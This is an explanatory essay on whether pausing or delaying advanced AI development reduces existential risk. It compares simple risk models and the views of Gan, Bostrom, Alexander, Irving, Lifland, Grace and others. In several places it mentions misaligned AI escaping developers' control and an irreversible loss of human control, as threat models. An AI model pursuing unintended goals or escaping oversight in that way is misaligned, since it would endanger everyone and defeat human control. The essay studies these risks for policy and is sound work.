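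Someone who accepts the asymmetry could avoid this by giving extra weight only to dangers with a known mechanism, such as an engineered virus, and not to remote effects that come about through many other people's choices. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, MacAskill and Mogensen consider several objections of this kind and conclude that they all fail.

A less extreme ban might forbid people to create any existential risk above one in a million. They could cross the street, but they would have to estimate the size of each risk they created. The ban would still forbid creating a 1% risk in order to remove a 90% one. Supporters who find that unacceptable have to make an exception when the existing risk is large enough, so they have to estimate that risk too.

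## A worked case: slowing the development of AI

People now raise the both-sides objection most often in arguments about AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". A permanent, worldwide state of this kind could also be an existential catastrophe.

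In this case, acting means going ahead with more capable AI as fast as companies can build it, and not acting means pausing. Going ahead is dangerous because AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and might escape their control. People might also misuse it, for instance to design a virus. Opponents of a pause point to three risks on the other side:

- Another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, might happen before advanced AI arrives to prevent it.
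- A less careful developer might take the lead.
- The pause might never end, and humanity would lose whatever advanced AI could have given it.

Each of these has its own mechanism, so they don't simply cancel the danger from AI. They all belong in the comparison.

### What a ten-year delay would do

In 2022 Stephen McAleese gave an early statement of the basic trade-off. Delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers that AI could reduce. A simple model needs only three numbers. Let s be the yearly existential risk while people wait, T the number of years of delay, and q the risk from AI when it arrives. If AI's safe arrival ends the other risks, then:

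total risk = 1 − (1 − s)^T × (1 − q)

Suppose that q is 10% now and that ten years of delay would cut it to 7%. Going ahead at once carries a total risk of 10%. The total risk of waiting depends on s:

| Yearly risk while waiting (s) | Total risk with a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.33% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 15.9% |

The break-even point is near 0.33% a year. A 20% existential risk over a century, at the high end of the estimates mentioned earlier, is about 0.22% a year, and those estimates include the danger from AI itself. On these figures, the delay is the safer option unless the other dangers grow quickly.

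Only dangers that AI would remove should count towards s, because the rest are background risk. If the other dangers add up to 0.5% a year and AI would remove two fifths of that risk, s is 0.2% a year. Someone who used the full 0.5% would wrongly conclude that waiting was more dangerous.

Ten years may not be the best length of delay. Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a rule for choosing it: the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more, proportionally, than the other dangers would lower the chance of surviving that year. If safety work cuts q by about 3.5% of its value each year, from 10% to 7% over ten years, the best delay is about 36 years when s is 0.1%, about 7 years when s is 0.3%, and zero when s is 1%.

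The danger from AI doesn't have to be enormous for a delay to make sense. *AI pause can be the best course of action* criticises people who think a pause could be justified only if AI had more than a 50% chance of ending in ruin. Suppose that ten years of work always removes three tenths of the risk from AI:

| Risk from AI now | Risk from AI after ten years | Waiting is safer if s is below |
|---|---|---|
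| 5% | 3.5% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 35% | 2.6% |

The model assumes that delay lowers q. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) separates three things that safe development depends on: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky it is, and the ability to hold back its capabilities when necessary. Delay lowers q only if people use the time to make progress on safety. If they make none, ten years of delay raises the total risk from 10% to 10.9%, even when s is only 0.1%.

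### How much safety a pause would buy

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the consequences of different assumptions about this effect. The paper models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

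Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The hazard has two parts. State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, so it builds up for as long as people use the model. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Meanwhile, safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

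If a lab pauses and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed, the cumulative hazard it saves per month of a short pause is:

m × A − w

Here, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of the model already in use. At the start of Gan's scenario, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The trade-off is the same as in the delay model, except that the danger of waiting comes from existing AI, and Gan doesn't count pandemics or wars.

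A month's pause does less good later in development, because the model in use by then is more dangerous and less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, and pausing begins to do more harm than good just before month 16.

The figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if AI is developed at full speed and about 40% under a system of government limits on risk. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research at the level that produces the 40%. Gan therefore assumes that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, so the paper is not evidence that it would.

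### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan also works out what a pause would do if safety research produced no knowledge at all. In that case:

change in cumulative hazard = (length of pause × hazard of the current model) − (hazard saved by passing through later stages faster)

A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waits. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the lab then moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. The net change of −0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 raise the probability instead, because the model that stays in use during the pause is by then too dangerous.

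It is odd that a pause helps by making later development faster, since many people fear that unused computing power will pile up and cause a dangerous rush when the pause ends. Gan's result requires step hazard to be proportional to speed, so that a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Gan acknowledges that the pause could raise the risk if rushing makes each advance more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once the last stage is complete and that early models are much safer than later ones. If state hazard were the same at every stage, a pause without learning would always add risk.

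Slowing down is different from pausing. If safety research produces nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of the lab's computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every stage, including the most dangerous ones.

### Pausing now or later

Some people accept that a pause might help but want to save it for when AI is more dangerous. A critic of *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagines campaigners demanding a pause before GPT-5, after which GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 all come out without disaster. By the time a dangerous model arrived, people might ridicule the idea of pausing. *AI pause the case for ASAP* answers similar worries by arguing that nobody can stop development at the exact moment when stopping becomes important, and that one pause would make later pauses more likely.

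Stronger models may be more useful for safety research, which is a technical argument for waiting to pause. Gan tests this with a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. A 12-month pause at the start then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, and a pause at the best moment, in month 9.2, cuts it by 47.9. Pausing too early therefore loses only about three points of the reduction, but pausing too late could lose far more, since half of the progress in capability happens in the last three of the 18 months. If people can't tell exactly how far along development is, it seems better to err on the early side.

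A pause can also delay AI by much less than its own length. Gan's 12-month pause at the start delays the final stage by only 5.2 months if the lab resumes with all the computing power it has gained. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. T in the delay model is the delay in the arrival of dangerous AI, so people who use a pause's announced length as T will overestimate its effect.

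### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom, whose aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive and not to minimise existential risk, assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when:

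(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to about 33%.

Bostrom then allows safety to improve with time. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. Very fast progress favours an early launch because people soon have most of the safety they could gain, and very slow progress often does too because waiting achieves little. Valuing distant years less than near ones tends to lengthen the best delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

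The ten-year delay discussed earlier shows how much the choice of aim matters. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, if that chance is constant. With a 10% risk from AI, an immediate launch gives people an average of about 1,260 more years. If they wait ten years for the risk to fall to 7%, more than a fifth of them die first, and the average falls to about 1,020 years. But with other existential risks at 0.1% a year, the same delay lowers total existential risk from 10% to 7.9%. Both calculations are correct, and they favor different choices because deaths from old age during the delay lower the average in Bostrom's calculation but don't affect existential risk.

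Häggström points out that Bostrom's model can recommend launching immediately even when doing so has a 95% chance of killing everyone. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse, because if anyone calls the advice reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents the people it is supposed to serve, since many of them care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

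The complaint about preferences is the most damaging, because it applies even if only people alive today count. If humanity goes extinct, a parent who wants their grandchildren to have children loses something that life expectancy doesn't measure. The complaint about research priorities doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that when future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Even if the calculation is right, it would be a mistake to quote the 97% as an acceptable level of existential risk.

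### What other developers would do

The delay model assumes humanity makes a single decision, but in practice one company or country might pause while others carried on. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, distinguishes a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades, from a fallback plan in case nobody can arrange one. Under the fallback plan, the most careful companies stay ahead until just before superintelligence, then stop and use their lead to try to make it safe. A six-month lead would give them six months of safety research with help from very advanced models.

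Alexander argues against the view that careful companies must stop at once whatever their rivals do, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). If these companies stop and the race continues, they give up the lead that the fallback plan depends on. But Alexander agrees that survival is most likely with a global pause, so his argument is only against pausing unilaterally.

In an example with invented figures, a careful company can go ahead now with a 10% existential risk, or pause for a year and cut the risk to 9%. If a less careful rival overtakes it during the pause, the risk is 15%. If the rival has a 60% chance of overtaking, the risk from pausing is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 9%, or 12.6%. Pausing is safer than going ahead only if that chance is below one in six. A reckless rival may be dangerous even if the careful company keeps its lead, so the comparison should include only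 the extra danger from losing the lead.

Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause. A company could stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody else followed. In the example, this would reduce the rival's chance of overtaking and might persuade the rival to pause as well. Irving also disputes that companies would more easily agree to pause on condition that others do. Such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

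The same problem arises between countries. Lifland quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, puts that lead at four to eight months. Lifland therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If those failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

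Gan shows how hard it is to promise both safety and speed. Suppose a government promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 5% and development no more than 12 months behind schedule, so that no rival catches up. In Gan's scenario, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the paper's main assumption. If it is at least 69% as productive, a lab can keep both by spending a year on safety research alone and then following its original development path a year late, while still putting its spare computing power into safety. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years. Gan doesn't model the rival, so the 12-month limit is reliable only if the estimate of how quickly a rival could catch up is accurate.

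### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably have that result. The post attributes progress in AI to two forces: the steady improvement of computer chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would then turn into an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress.

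Chips would keep improving during such a winter, so this is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent one. Whether a long delay would be worse than going ahead depends largely on whether the money for safety research would disappear too. Suppose a pause led to a 50-year winter, with other risks at 0.1% a year. If safety work continued to cut the risk from AI by three tenths every decade, the total risk would be about 6.5%, compared with 10% for going ahead. If safety research stopped after the first ten years, leaving the risk from AI at 7%, the total would be about 11.5%.

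Matthew Barnett is unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but sees a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban for political reasons. Bans on some other technologies, such as altering the human genome, have no obvious end and may last until nobody can enforce them. These precedents deserve serious attention, but not every moratorium lasts. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. AI would also bring far more money and military power than editing embryos does, so governments would have stronger reasons to lift or break a ban.

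Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with failing to stop a dangerous AI, and that badly designed rules would mostly slow things down. Grace thinks there is little risk that people would stop and then not restart for an extremely long time, since they would hardly forget a technology as valuable as its supporters say it is. Grace compares people with this worry to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

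Grace's claim about the size of the two mistakes depends partly on the claim about restarting. If a pause were likely to be permanent, and if humanity could not achieve most of its potential without superintelligence, stopping too much would be an existential catastrophe. Let u be the probability that the pause never ends, and count that outcome as a total loss:

total risk = 1 − (1 − s)^T × (1 − q) × (1 − u)

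In the ten-year example with s at 0.1%, the pause is safer only if u is below about 2.3%, which Barnett's "considerable chance" would clearly exceed. This limit counts a permanent pause as a total loss, which is too harsh, because humanity would survive and might still have a good future. The limit would rise to about 4.5% if a permanent pause destroyed half of the future's value, and to over 20% if it destroyed only a tenth, a loss too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

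The limit also depends on how dangerous AI is. If a ten-year pause would cut the risk from AI from 50% to 35%, pausing remains safer until u, the chance that the pause becomes permanent, reaches about 22%, even if a permanent pause counts as a total loss. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore accept a substantial chance of a permanent pause, while people who put the danger at a few percent have reason to worry about one.

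### Whether the estimates are good enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of estimating the probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for AI. The third way is personal judgement. Some forecasters have good records on ordinary political and economic questions, but this doesn't show that they can judge the probability of an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

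The published estimates vary. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75%, Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10% for a comparable outcome. Some of the variation comes from people estimating different events over different periods, but much of it is real disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat any one of these figures as a measurement.

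Unreliable estimates of the danger from AI don't show that governments should let development continue, because estimates of the probability that a pause would never end, or that a rival would take the lead, are just as unreliable. If poor estimates can't justify a pause, they can't show that going ahead is safer either. Allowing development to continue is also a policy, and a government that chooses it because nobody has proved the danger is requiring proof only from those who favor a pause.

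People can also make some comparisons without precise figures. Suppose that the risk from AI is now between 5% and 50%, that a ten-year delay would remove three tenths of it, and that other dangers add 0.1% a year. The delay lowers the total risk throughout that range, so people don't need to agree on a number within it. But this conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the risk from AI is only 1%, the delay reduces it to 0.7% but raises the total to 1.7%, because the other dangers add 1% over the decade. No one has good evidence for the three-tenths reduction either. Policies that help at every level of risk are worth adopting in any case, but a government would still have to decide whether to pause.

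### The estimates that drive the disagreement

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most. The starting point is a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 7%, with other dangers at 0.1% a year (all the figures are invented):

| Change to the assumptions | Total risk of going ahead | Total risk of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.9% |
| Delay makes AI no safer | 10% | 10.9% |
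| Other dangers are 1% a year | 10% | 15.9% |
| A less careful developer has an even chance of taking the lead, which makes the risk from AI 15% | 10% | 11.9% |
| The pause has a 10% chance of never ending, which counts as a total loss | 10% | 17.1% |
| The risk from AI is 50% and falls to 35% | 50% | 35.6% |

The risk from other dangers has a large effect in the table only because it is ten times higher in that row. It would have to more than triple from 0.1% a year to reverse the result, and few people in this dispute rely on a figure that high, so McAleese's trade-off is seldom the main reason they disagree.

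More depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the risk from AI. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If Lifland is right, a pause of a few months would lower the risk only slightly, and a much longer one would be needed. But a longer pause would give rivals more time to catch up unless they paused too. Alexander and Irving disagree mainly about how rivals would respond, while Grace and wolajacy disagree mainly about whether development would restart.

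Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive seem to matter less. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but they agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. They also disagreed about how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink humans would treat us, and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. If good behaviour in present models is weak evidence about much more capable ones, the risk from AI may be high enough to justify a long pause, even with a small chance that the pause becomes permanent. That small chance may outweigh the risk from AI if the evidence is strong.
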